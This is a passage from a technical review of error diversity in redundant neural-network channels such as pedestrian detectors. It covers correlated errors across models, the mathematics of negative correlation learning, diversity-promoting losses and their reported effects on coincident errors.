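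Combining a transformer with a convolutional network brought no special advantage here either. Pairing RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, with the other detectors gave a coverage of 0.90 to 0.92. The best pair was FCOS and SSD, both convolutional, at 0.93. This is surprising because SSD did so badly with the YOLO networks, and it shows how hard it is to predict a good pair from the quality or type of its members.

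Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third detector that has low certainty with each of the first two. In their example, adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD gives a coverage of 0.947, compared with 0.941 when YOLOv11n is added instead. That is a small difference to base a rule on, and a developer who already has every detector's output can calculate the coverage of each trio directly.

### How the voting rule decides the result

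Coverage rose with every added channel, but the final detections often got worse. With five detectors, mAP was 0.563 if any detector could report an object and 0.410 if all had to agree. YOLOv8n alone scored between the two, so the same detectors, with the same errors, did better or worse than it depending on how their outputs were combined. With five camera positions, every combination rule did worse than the centre camera alone.

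The best result, 0.609, came from using four detectors and keeping objects that at least half of them reported. The result fell to 0.559 with a fifth detector, SSD, which was the weakest. The fifth detector also raised the number needed to keep an object from two to three.

YOLOv8n is also a weak baseline. RetinaNet alone reached an mAP of 0.588, and the best pair or trio from the seven detectors reached 0.593. Only the vote among four detectors clearly improved on RetinaNet. A developer who cared only about mAP could therefore have got most of the benefit by replacing YOLOv8n with RetinaNet, without any redundancy.

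Across the 35 trios, mAP correlated with coverage at 0.72 when any detector could report an object, and at 0.41 when all had to agree. A rule that accepts a single report can use what only one detector finds, whereas a rule that requires agreement throws it away. (Some of the correlation probably arises because better detectors raise both numbers.)

The voting rule also determined whether combining networks improved accuracy on traffic signs. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three networks with different architectures on the same images. The best network classified 98.13% of test signs correctly. A majority vote among the three was correct on 97.88%, partly because the system used the weakest network's answer when all three disagreed. Adding up the networks' probabilities, with more weight for the safer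 networks, raised accuracy to 98.40%.

That improvement is about 17 signs out of some 6,300. The number of dangerous confusions, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, fell from 17 for the best network to 11. Both gains are small, but the majority vote achieved neither. It was less accurate than the best network and also made 17 dangerous confusions. Gao and colleagues did not report how often all three networks were wrong together, so the results do not show how much any rule for combining them could have improved accuracy.

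### Language and vision-language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared many more pairs of models. Among 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on about 12,000 questions, most of which had more answer options, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

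In the larger collection, two models agreed on a wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often if they were built on the same base architecture, and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company. In the smaller collection, two models agreed about 13 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points more often if they came from the same company.

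The study counted only the questions that both models got wrong, and a better pair has fewer of those, so the result does not mean that better models have more coincident errors. Those questions may also be ones with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Still, the result is bad for voting, because two models that make the same mistake can outvote a third that is right.

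Models from different companies may also be very similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, so this was not a coincidence based on a handful of cases.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from eight families. Models in the same family shared training data and methods as well as architecture. On three sets of questions, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.59 to 0.73 within families and 0.46 to 0.58 between them. Choosing models from different families therefore reduced the correlation, but most of it remained.

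From these correlations, Bugaud estimated that the 17 models had as much error diversity as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. The estimate depends on the method, since the formula for effective ensemble size gives only about 1.7 for an average correlation of 0.55.

On questions that required reading text in an image, a vote weighted by the models' accuracy was right 85.9% of the time, three points more than the best single model. The vote beat the best model by only 0.4 points on general questions, and did slightly worse than it on questions that required several steps of reasoning. On two of the three sets, using only the best model from each family gave nearly the same result as using all 17.

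Shared errors caused some of the lost accuracy. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best model was right and the weighted vote was wrong. Giving each family a single vote corrected the vote on about a fifth to a quarter of these questions, but it also gave weak families more influence, which made the overall result worse on the text-reading questions.

For almost 99% of the general questions, at least one of the 17 models gave the right answer. The vote was right far less often. A system could do better than the vote if it could recognise the right answer, but it usually has no way to do so when the models disagree.

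Models from different families can make similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. The average errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 across questions, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with asking each model repeatedly, but none of nearly 5,000 mixtures was significantly better than the best model alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell whether the shared errors came from similar training text or from the questions, but mistakes in the answer key explained little of them.

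### What carries over to perception channels

For pedestrian detectors, the ranking of the techniques is probably more reliable than the numbers. Changing the random start or the learning rate adds little diversity, changing the architecture adds somewhat more, and changing the data and training objective together adds the most. The detector experiments support the benefit of changing the architecture, but Nagao and Machida did not vary the training objective or data separately from the architecture.

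The correlations come from networks that were wrong on about a quarter of their inputs. If they also held for detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians, two copies with different random starts would both miss about 0.76% of pedestrians, and a pair as different as ResNet-50 and ALIGN would both miss about 0.38%. The more different pair would have half as many shared misses, but still 38 times the 0.01% expected if the detectors failed independently. The correlation between such accurate detectors could also be higher, because people who are almost invisible in the image may account for more of the remaining misses as detectors improve.

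ALIGN's success is also hard to copy directly, because it matched whole photographs with descriptions, while a car's detector has to locate every person in view many times a second. A developer could start one detector from a network trained on captions and the other from one trained on labels. But fitting both to the same labelled street scenes might remove some of the difference between them, as fitting ALIGN to ImageNet's labels did.

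The tendency of language models to choose the same wrong answer matters for traffic signs, because when two channels both misread a sign, only a difference between their readings reveals the error. When two detectors both miss a pedestrian, both report an empty road, so there is no difference to notice. Developers of pedestrian detectors therefore need to count coincident misses separately from false alarms, which none of these studies did for different architectures.

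Counting coincident misses takes little work once the detectors exist. Running each of seven candidates once on the same labelled images is enough to compare all 21 possible pairs. The count could also show that two products from different suppliers are nearly the same network. The pair with the fewest coincident misses will lead partly by luck, so the developer should measure it again on images not used to choose it.

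## How does negative correlation learning work?

Negative correlation learning (NCL) trains the networks together and makes the difference between their outputs part of the loss. Developers who vary the data or the architecture instead train each network separately and can only hope that the networks will fail on different inputs. NCL is easiest to understand when the output is a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian.

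### Why disagreement helps an average

Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres away. Network A estimates 8 metres and network B estimates 13. Their average, 10.5 metres, is closer to the true distance than either estimate because the two errors have opposite signs and largely cancel.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for this gain, known as the ambiguity decomposition:

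squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

A's squared error is 4 and B's is 9, so the average squared error is 6.5. Each output is 2.5 from the group average, a squared distance of 6.25. The squared error of the group average is therefore 6.5 − 6.25, or 0.25.

The proof takes a few lines. Write f for a network's output, m for the average of all the outputs and y for the truth. Since f − y = (f − m) + (m − y), squaring gives

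(f − y)² = (f − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(f − m)(m − y)

Averaging over the networks eliminates the last term, because the differences f − m add up to zero and m − y is the same for every network. This leaves the formula above with its terms in a different order.

The squared distance from the average is never negative, so the squared error of the networks' average output is never larger than the average squared error of the individual networks. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that measuring this distance requires no labels. A large distance means that the networks' average error is also large, but, as with plain disagreement, a small distance doesn't mean that the error is small.

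Making the networks disagree as much as possible does not necessarily minimise the error of their average, because moving an output changes the average error as well as the distance. If A and B had estimated 13 and 18 metres, they would be as far apart as before, but the squared error of their average would be 30.25. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, show that the two terms on the right of the formula have a component in common, so a developer cannot maximise one and ignore the other.

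### The loss and the training loop

A network that trains alone usually minimises half its squared error, ½(f − y)². Liu and Yao, in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), added a penalty that depends on the other networks. For network i, the loss is

½(fᵢ − y)² + lambda × (fᵢ − m) × (sum of fⱼ − m over the other networks)

The diversity weight, lambda, sets the strength of the penalty. Each network's output fᵢ differs from the group average m by fᵢ − m. These differences add up to zero across the group, so the other networks' differences add up to −(fᵢ − m). Multiplying that sum by the network's own difference gives a penalty of −(fᵢ − m)², which lowers the loss as the network's output moves away from the group average.

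Negative correlation learning is named for its aim of making the networks' errors negatively correlated. If two networks have the same variance across training runs and zero covariance, averaging their outputs halves the variance. If the covariance is negative, so that one network tends to be too high when the other is too low, averaging reduces the variance by more than half.

To train a network, the developer needs the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small increase in the output. Liu and Yao used

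gradient = (fᵢ − y) − lambda × (fᵢ − m)

Training moves the output in the opposite direction to the gradient. The first part pulls the output towards the truth and the second pushes it away from the group average. In the version that Brown and colleagues give, the training loop works as follows:

1. Start each network from different random weights.
2. Run all the networks on one training example and average their outputs.
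3. Calculate the gradient for each network from its own output, the average and the truth.
4. Multiply this gradient by the effect of each weight on the network's output, and move the weight a small step in the opposite direction.
5. Go on to the next example, and repeat the whole training set as many times as necessary.

After training, the system averages the networks' outputs on each new input.

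### What the diversity weight does

For the pedestrian at 10 metres, this table shows how strongly one training step pushes each estimate up or down:

| Lambda | Push on A, now at 8 | Push on B, now at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up 2 | down 3 |
| 0.5 | up 0.75 | down 1.75 |
| 0.8 | none | down 1 |
| 1 | down 0.5 | down 0.5 |

When the penalty's weight is 0, each network trains independently. When it is 1, training pushes both networks' estimates equally, based only on the error of their average. The average is half a metre too high, so A's estimate moves down even though it is already too low.

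Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, write the loss of the whole group in a way that makes this clearer:

(1 − lambda) × average squared error + lambda × squared error of the average

At a lambda of 1, only the second term is left, and the group trains as one large network whose last step is averaging. None of its parts has to be accurate alone. Outputs of 8 and 12, or even −90 and 110, have the same loss as outputs of 10 and 10, because each pair averages 10. This may be acceptable in an ensemble, but a redundant channel has to be able to do the job by itself.

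*Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* explains that training the group as one network also makes it more likely to fit the noise in the training data. Reeve and Brown proved that the best lambda is always below 1 when the data is noisy and training changes only the networks' final layers.

When lambda is above 1, the weight on the average squared error becomes negative, so the loss falls as the individual networks get worse. Suppose the target is 10 and the two networks output 10 − d and 10 + d. Their average is correct, and each has a squared error of d². With a lambda of 1.1, the loss is −0.1 × d², which keeps falling as d grows, so training drives the outputs apart without limit.

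Brown and colleagues proved a looser upper limit on lambda of M/(M − 1) for M networks, which is 2 for two networks and about 1.11 for ten. They considered the effect of changing one weight at a time, so their proof doesn't cover cases where the networks move apart simultaneously. Reeve and Brown cite a later proof that the weights diverge at any lambda above 1.

Papers also measure the diversity weight on different scales. Liu and Yao derived their gradient by treating the group average as a constant, although it changes whenever one of the outputs does. They then simplified the result using a fact that holds only for the true average. Brown and colleagues redid the calculation without this inconsistency and got the same gradient, but with lambda replaced by 2 × gamma × (1 − 1/M), where gamma is their diversity weight and M is the number of networks. The two scales agree for two networks,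 but for twelve, gammas of 0.5 and 1 correspond to lambdas of about 0.92 and 1.83, and the second is far past the limit.

A gamma of 0.5 worked best for twelve small networks trained to predict a chemical property of drug-like molecules. Their squared error on test data was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for twelve networks trained separately. NCL generally helped most with large groups of very simple networks, but two older ensemble methods, bagging and boosting, clearly beat it at predicting house prices. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning*, later applied the idea to deep networks that count crowds and estimate people's ages from photographs.

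### Why votes are different

When estimates are averaged, one that is too low can offset one that is too high. But in a majority vote, if two of three detectors miss a pedestrian, the result is still a miss, even if they failed for different reasons.

The ambiguity decomposition does not hold for votes, where the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) discuss a replacement by Brown and Kuncheva for tasks with two possible answers, which uses the share of networks that disagree with the majority. The vote's error is the average error minus this share where the majority is right, and plus this share where it is wrong.

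Suppose three detectors decide by majority vote, and two report a person while the third reports an empty road. If there is a person, the detectors' average error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, so voting helped. If the road is empty, their average error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, so voting hurt. The outputs are the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether the disagreement helped without knowing the label. Wood and colleagues prove that the label is also needed under any other rule for combining the outputs.

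More disagreement can even make a vote worse. In this invented example, three detectors each miss the pedestrian in two of six images, and only the arrangement of their misses changes:

| Arrangement of the misses | Average disagreement with the majority | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three miss the same two images | 0 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| A different pair misses each of three images | 1/6 | 3 of 6 | none |
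| One detector misses each of the six images | 1/3 | none | none |

The detectors disagree more in the second row than in the first, but their majority is wrong more often, making the second row the worst of the three arrangements for a majority vote. A car that brakes when any detector reports a person would still stop for all six pedestrians in that row.

### Diversity in the loss of a classifier

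Classifiers usually train by minimising cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. They use this loss rather than a count of right and wrong answers because it changes smoothly with the weights, while a small change in a weight rarely changes the count. Cross-entropy also has an exact decomposition if the system combines the networks' probabilities in the right way.

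Wood and colleagues show that the right way to combine the networks' outputs depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, it is the normalised geometric mean, which multiplies the networks' probabilities for each class, takes the M-th root, where M is the number of networks, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as averaging the networks' raw scores and then applying softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

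Take again the two detectors that put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9 and 0.05, with an ordinary average of 0.475. Their normalised geometric mean is about 0.41. The cross-entropy losses are:

| | Person present | No one present |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of the two detectors | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Loss of the ordinary average | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reduction from ordinary averaging | 0.81 | 0.53 |
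| Loss of the geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Reduction from the geometric mean | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The geometric mean reduces the loss by the same amount whether or not anyone is there, so this reduction can be calculated without a label and used to measure diversity. The reduction from ordinary averaging is never negative either, but its size depends on the correct answer. Neither method is always better, and in this example each has the lower loss in one of the two columns. The geometric mean is also below 0.5, so a car that brakes at 0.5 still would not brake.

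Wood and colleagues extend the decomposition from single inputs to the loss that a training process produces on average:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the part of the loss that no network could avoid. Bias is the error of a network's typical prediction over many training runs, and variance measures how much its predictions change from run to run. A change that increases diversity can also increase bias or variance. In a test on handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks did better as a group because their bias and variance were lower.

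If all the networks are of the same kind, diversity can at most cancel the variance. The bias remains, so averaging any number of them won't remove a mistake that such networks typically make. Combining different kinds of network can also lower the bias, which is a theoretical reason to vary the architecture as well as the random initial weights.

Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020), in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, extended NCL itself to other losses. They approximated the loss near the average output by a quadratic curve, which is exact for squared error because that loss is already quadratic. For cross-entropy it leaves a remainder, which can grow as the outputs move apart. Their final training loss avoids the approximation:

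lambda × loss of the combined output + (1 − lambda) × average loss of the networks

Reeve and Brown use the same blend for squared error. For cross-entropy, Buschjäger and colleagues average the raw scores, so the decomposition by Wood and colleagues applies exactly. The blend therefore equals the average loss minus lambda times the diversity. In their image-classification tests, a high lambda worked better for small networks than for large ones.

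*Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2022) keeps the ordinary average of the probabilities. It shows that the loss of this average equals the networks' average loss minus a measure of how much the networks differ in the probability they give to the correct class. For the two detectors above, this measure is the 0.81 in the table when a person is present. The training loss combines each network's cross-entropy with lambda times its distance from the group on this measure. The paper's formula adds this distance, which would make the networks more alike, whereas the decomposition implies subtracting it. The plus sign is probably a misprint, although one sentence in the paper also describes the training as reducing the distance.

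To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues split one network's features into eight parts and trained a small classifier on each. These classifiers are not redundant channels, because if the shared network misses a pedestrian, all eight work from the same deficient features.

Another approach is to train the networks one after another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks*, describe AdaBoost.NC, which uses the earlier networks' right and wrong answers to weight each training example. They considered this too coarse because it ignores the probabilities behind the answers. In their method, each new network's loss is lower when its probabilities differ from those of the group trained so far.

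### A better average can mean more coincident errors

Negative correlation learning lowers the error of the networks' combined output. Some systems need only one channel to be correct, and training to lower the combined error can make that less likely.

Suppose the pedestrian is 10 metres away and an estimate counts as correct if it is within 1 metre. A estimates 10 and B estimates 13, so A is right and B is wrong. With a lambda of 1, training pushes both estimates down equally until their average is 10:

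| | A | B | Squared error of the average | Correct channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 13 | 2.25 | A |
| After | 8.5 | 11.5 | 0 | none |

The average is now perfect, but both channels are wrong. Their errors have opposite signs, which is what NCL is designed to produce, but rho and the coincident error rate depend only on whether each channel is right or wrong.

A smaller lambda weakens this effect but does not remove it. With lambda at 0.5, the first step still pushes A down, away from the correct answer. If the networks are flexible enough to fit the example exactly, both will eventually reach 10, because any lambda below 1 keeps some weight on their individual errors. The conflict therefore matters most on inputs the networks cannot fit well, which are also where a second channel is most useful.

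Classifiers have the same problem. The detectors that gave a real pedestrian probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 stop the car, because it brakes if either detector reaches 0.5. A pair that both gave her 0.45 would not stop it. Yet for every lambda from 0 to 1, the loss that Buschjäger and colleagues use is lower for the second pair, at 0.80, than for the first, where it ranges from 0.90 to 1.55.

A loss for the either-rule would have to focus on the better detector in each image with a pedestrian and on the worse detector in each image without one, because a single false alarm is enough to make the car brake. Stochastic multiple choice learning, an earlier method that Buschjäger and colleagues tested for comparison, comes close to the first requirement by updating only the network with the smallest loss on each example. On an empty road, however, it would leave the detector that raised the false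 alarm uncorrected.

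## Do diversity-promoting losses reduce coincident errors in deep networks?

Several studies have used a diversity-promoting loss to improve the combined output of deep networks, but few counted how often the networks were wrong together.

### Where the losses have helped

The largest gains come from a task in which the output is a number. In their 2019 work on deep NCL, Zhang and colleagues estimated how many people appear in photographs of crowds. One network extracted features from each photograph, and 64 small output layers, each using a different part of those features, made estimates that the system averaged. The table compares the NCL loss with ordinary squared error:

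| Photographs | Average error, squared-error loss | Average error, NCL loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF_CC_50 (very dense crowds) | 394 people | 288 people | 27% |
| Shanghaitech A (from the internet) | 105 people | 74 people | 30% |
| Shanghaitech B (busy streets) | 40 people | 19 people | 54% |

Zhang and colleagues did not train a set of separate networks for comparison, because that would have taken far more computing time. The most useful baseline is therefore missing, since a developer of redundant channels would otherwise build separate networks. The crowd-counting results also give only the error of the averaged estimate, so they do not show whether the 64 estimates were wrong on different photographs.

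The gains in classification are much smaller. In the 2022 method that splits one network's features among eight classifiers, Zhang and colleagues compared the diversity loss with the same eight classifiers trained without it. These are the results with a ResNet-50:

| Images | One network | Eight classifiers, lambda = 0 | Eight classifiers, diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.80% | 94.85% | 95.05% |
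| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 77.39% | 78.42% | 79.05% |
| ImageNet | 76.14% | 76.51% | 76.82% |

The loss itself added 0.2 to 0.6 points. The diversity weight, lambda, never rose above 0.01 for these networks, so the pressure to differ was very weak.

This study measured diversity by the angle between the classifiers' weights. That angle shows whether the classifiers use their features differently, but it does not show whether they are wrong on different images. Different weights may not even produce different features. *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) reports that pushing convolutional filters apart did not make the features meaningfully more diverse, and applies the loss to the features instead.

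One recent study reports error overlap, although its task is far from perception. In *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles*, Krieg, Bezner and ten Brink (2026) trained ten small decoders, programs that recover messages corrupted by noise. On each example, they updated only the decoder with the smallest loss. The system's failure rate fell from 0.81% to 0.28%, although every decoder became worse on its own. Of the messages that either decoder in a pair got wrong, the average share that both got wrong fell from 88.5% before training to 31.5% afterwards.

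The first figure is high partly because the decoders started as almost identical copies, and some of the fall comes from the extra errors that each decoder now makes alone. But the choice of loss mattered, because updating all ten decoders on every example made the system's failure rate rise during training.

A valid decoder message also has to satisfy a set of arithmetic checks, so the system can discard many wrong outputs before choosing the most likely of the rest. A decoder that specialises in some messages therefore does little harm on the others. Pedestrian detectors have no such check to show which one is right when they disagree.

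### Penalising a repeated mistake

Gottschalk and colleagues designed a loss aimed more directly at shared errors. It adds a penalty only when one network is wrong, and the penalty grows with the probability that another network gives to the same wrong answer. If that probability is q, then

penalty = −ln(1 − q)

Suppose network A reads a handwritten "l" as an "i". The penalty is 0.92 if network B gives "i" a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 if B gives it 0.1. Training minimises the networks' ordinary cross-entropy plus lambda times this penalty.

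B can reduce the penalty by moving probability to the correct letter, "l", or to another wrong letter, such as "t". Only the cross-entropy distinguishes the two. When there are just two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", there is no other wrong answer, so 1 − q is the probability of the correct answer and the penalty equals B's cross-entropy. The loss then simply gives more weight in B's training to the images that A gets wrong.

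Gottschalk and colleagues first trained two networks on the EMNIST letters. As lambda rose from 0 to 200, the correlation between the networks' errors (rho) fell from about 0.7 to below 0.3, and their average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. If the two networks were equally accurate at lambda = 200, they both misclassified the same image roughly 14% of the time, about twice as often as at lambda = 0.

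A milder penalty worked better. Joint accuracy began at about 93.5% and rose by almost one point near a lambda of 7.5, where rho was about 0.5. The paper defines joint accuracy both as the share of images that at least one network gets right and as the accuracy of the answer with the highest total probability. The figures fit the first definition better, because an accuracy of 91.2% and a rho of 0.71 imply that at least one network was right on 93.5% of images. If that is the definition used, the penalty reduced the share of images that both networks got wrong from 6.5% to about 5.6%, a drop of roughly a seventh.

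With five networks, the result depends on how many of them have to be right:

| Share of EMNIST images | Trained separately | Lambda = 1 | Lambda = 10 | Lambda = 100 | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one network right | 96% | 96% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| At least three right | 92% | 92% | 90% | 64% | 99.6% |
| At least four right | 90% | 89% | 85% | 49% | 95% |
| All five right | 85% | 84% | 76% | 30% | 68% |
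| *Average accuracy* | 91% | 91% | 88% | 63% | 92% |
| *Mean rho* | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0 |

(The last column applies the binomial formula to the accuracy of 92.45% that the paper uses for its own reference values. The paper gives 72% and 32% for at least four and all five, which do not fit the formula.)

At a lambda of 10, the share of images that all five networks got wrong fell from 4% to about 3%, though rounding could account for part of that difference. The share that two or more networks got wrong rose from 10% to 15%. Rho fell considerably, but the networks became less accurate, so coincident errors, as usually defined, became more common.

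A lambda of 100 gave the lowest rho in the table and the worst results in every other row. One network stayed at 91% accuracy while the weakest dropped to 39%. The weaker networks' errors were also strongly correlated, which surprised Gottschalk and colleagues. The form of the penalty may explain this correlation, since the penalty is small when several networks misread the same letter, as long as each gives a different wrong answer.

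They reported the CIFAR-10 results only by confidence group, sorting the images into eight equal groups as they had for separate training data. At a lambda of 7.5, rho fell from 1.0 to 0.89 in the most confident group and from 0.94 to 0.63 in the third. On EMNIST, rho stayed at 0.96 or above throughout the more confident half but fell from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least confident group. The penalty therefore weakened the link between confident errors on CIFAR-10, but without the accuracies we can't calculate whether coincident errors also fell.

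Gottschalk and colleagues also tried a loss that directly penalises the correlation between errors. It pushed rho below zero but improved the five-network results even less. Other losses, meant to make the networks' outputs independent or negatively correlated, made training uncontrollable.

### Confident answers have little room to differ

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, give one explanation for such disappointing results. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four image classifiers, using four losses that could encourage or discourage differences between the networks' outputs.

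Encouraging networks to differ improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, three ResNet-18s reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 71.1% when the loss gave half its weight to the combined output, and to 70.2% when it gave nine tenths.

The explanation concerns images that the networks already classify confidently and correctly. Suppose two detectors both look at a pedestrian, and training pushes their probabilities 0.3 apart:

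| View of the pedestrian | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Poor | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the clear view, neither detector's probability for the correct answer can rise much, so the detectors can differ only if one becomes less sure of that answer. In the poor view, one probability can rise as the other falls, without changing their average. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so most of their predictions resemble those in the clear view. Small networks have more predictions like those in the poor view.

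Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which the diversity loss had made the networks differ most. An ordinary ensemble would have classified most of these images correctly, so the loss had created much of its diversity where there were no errors to correct. To change only the wrong answers, a loss would need a way to identify errors in advance, which the system lacks.

Numerical estimates don't have this problem, because an estimate of 10 metres can move up as easily as down. Abe and colleagues confirmed that large networks predicting numbers can benefit when training encourages diversity, which fits the good crowd-counting results. The explanation may also fit the small gains from splitting one network into eight classifiers. In a CIFAR-10 test, most of those classifiers were 60% to 90% accurate alone, compared with 94% together, so they resembled small networks more than large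 ones.

The results in the table are more favourable for redundant channels. A car that brakes if either detector reaches 0.5 still brakes in the clear view and now also brakes in the poor one. The system misses fewer people, even though the average in the first row is worse. Abe and colleagues measured the quality of the combined prediction and did not report how often all the networks were wrong at once, so their results do not settle whether coincident errors rose. But the individual networks got worse as diversity increased, which makes a large reduction in coincident errors less likely.

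One study built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks and found a simpler way to improve ensembles than adding a diversity-promoting loss. At a given level of individual performance, mixing architectures helped slightly. Choosing better networks helped far more, even though their outputs were more similar.

### Differences that cancel out

In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) studied the extreme case where lambda is 1, so training minimises only the loss of the combined output.

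Since the combined output is also what the test measures, this might seem the ideal training method. It did worse than separate training for all eight architectures they tried on ImageNet:

| Networks in the ensemble | Accuracy, trained separately | Accuracy, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| 3 DenseNet | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| 5 SqueezeNet | 56.3% | 42.7% |

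The proposed explanation is learner collusion, in which the networks shift their outputs in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the average. Suppose two networks, A and B, give identical estimates of every pedestrian's distance, always within half a metre of the truth. If A then adds 5 metres to every estimate and B subtracts 5, their average stays the same, but the squared difference between each network's estimate and the average rises from 0 to 25. By that measure the networks are now very diverse, although neither has learned anything that the other has not.

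If an estimate counts as correct within 1 metre, both redundant channels were right about every pedestrian before the shift and are wrong about every pedestrian after it, so neither can provide a correct estimate when the other fails.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for three signs of this in networks that predict numbers from four tabular datasets. The first sign, excessive diversity, stayed fairly low for most values of lambda, then rose sharply as lambda approached 1, often far above the squared error of the combined estimate.

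They then removed each network's constant shift, which leaves the average unchanged. At a lambda of 1, this typically eliminated about half of the diversity. The other half may include shifts that vary with the input, or useful differences, and the test does not distinguish between them.

In the final test, some of the networks were switched off at random. With lambda near 1, the remaining networks did much worse because their shifts were no longer cancelled out. At lower values, switching off networks had little effect. This test matters most for safety systems, where one channel has to keep working when another fails.

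The explanation is less certain for classifiers, whose probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Jeffares and colleagues showed that joint training lowers classifiers' accuracy and widens the gap between their loss on training images and on new ones, but the test with constant shifts covered only numerical estimates. They also found that these problems typically appear only as lambda approaches 1. A moderate lambda might therefore avoid collusion, although it could still disturb confident correct answers, as Abe and colleagues describe.

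### Attempts to avoid these problems

The objection about confident answers applies only partly to the penalty used by Gottschalk and colleagues, which has no effect on images that every network classifies correctly. But a large network may classify nearly all of its training images correctly. If each network is wrong on only 50 of 50,000 training images, the penalty affects at most 100 images for any pair of networks, and many of those may be mislabeled. The networks in the EMNIST experiments had only two convolutional layers and were wrong on about 9% of test images, so those results may overstate how well the penalty would work on large networks.

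In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) switched off a negative correlation learning (NCL) penalty whenever a network was wrong. This avoids pushing the network further from the right answer, but it still encourages differences when the network is right, which is where Abe and colleagues found them harmful. Neither this nor the other penalties on similar predictions made the ensembles more resistant to corrupted images.

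The same experiments show that training can be very sensitive to the diversity weight, lambda. With three ResNet-50s on ImageNet, values above 0.2 kept the networks from learning. The ensemble trained to give different predictions reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for three different architectures trained separately. The different architectures also gave more varied answers on misclassified images, scoring 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46. They needed no special loss, though some of their accuracy advantage may come from including stronger architectures.

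The networks can also be trained one after another, so that the first is finished and can no longer shift its outputs to cancel those of the second. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models this way with an NCL loss, because joint training can collapse to poor solutions. On unfamiliar text, the resulting ensembles did not differ significantly from ensembles whose members varied only by chance. Sequential training may remove one cause of failure, but a new network can still become different by giving wrong answers where it would otherwise have been correct.

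Shared layers solve a different problem, the cost of running several networks. For ImageNet, the version of ResNet-50 with eight classifiers had 36 million weights, compared with about 205 million for eight complete networks. Zhang and colleagues also tested how much accuracy this economy costs on CIFAR-100, by letting the eight branches separate at different depths:

| Share of weights in common | Combined accuracy |
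|---|---|
| 91% | 79.05% |
| 36% | 79.70% |
| 6% | 80.04% |
| None (eight separate networks) | 80.26% |

Eight separate networks did better than eight branches trained with the diversity loss. The branched design may still suit a single channel on a small computer.

(Researchers also use diversity losses to make it harder for one deliberately altered image to fool every network, but success there need not reduce errors on ordinary images.)

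### What a useful loss would have to target

A loss for a car that brakes if either detector reports a pedestrian could treat the two probabilities, pA and pB, as separate chances of braking:

- with a pedestrian: −ln[1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB)]
- on an empty road: −ln[(1 − pA)(1 − pB)]

For two pairs of outputs, this gives:

| Detectors' probabilities | Loss with a pedestrian | Loss on an empty road |
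|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.35 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

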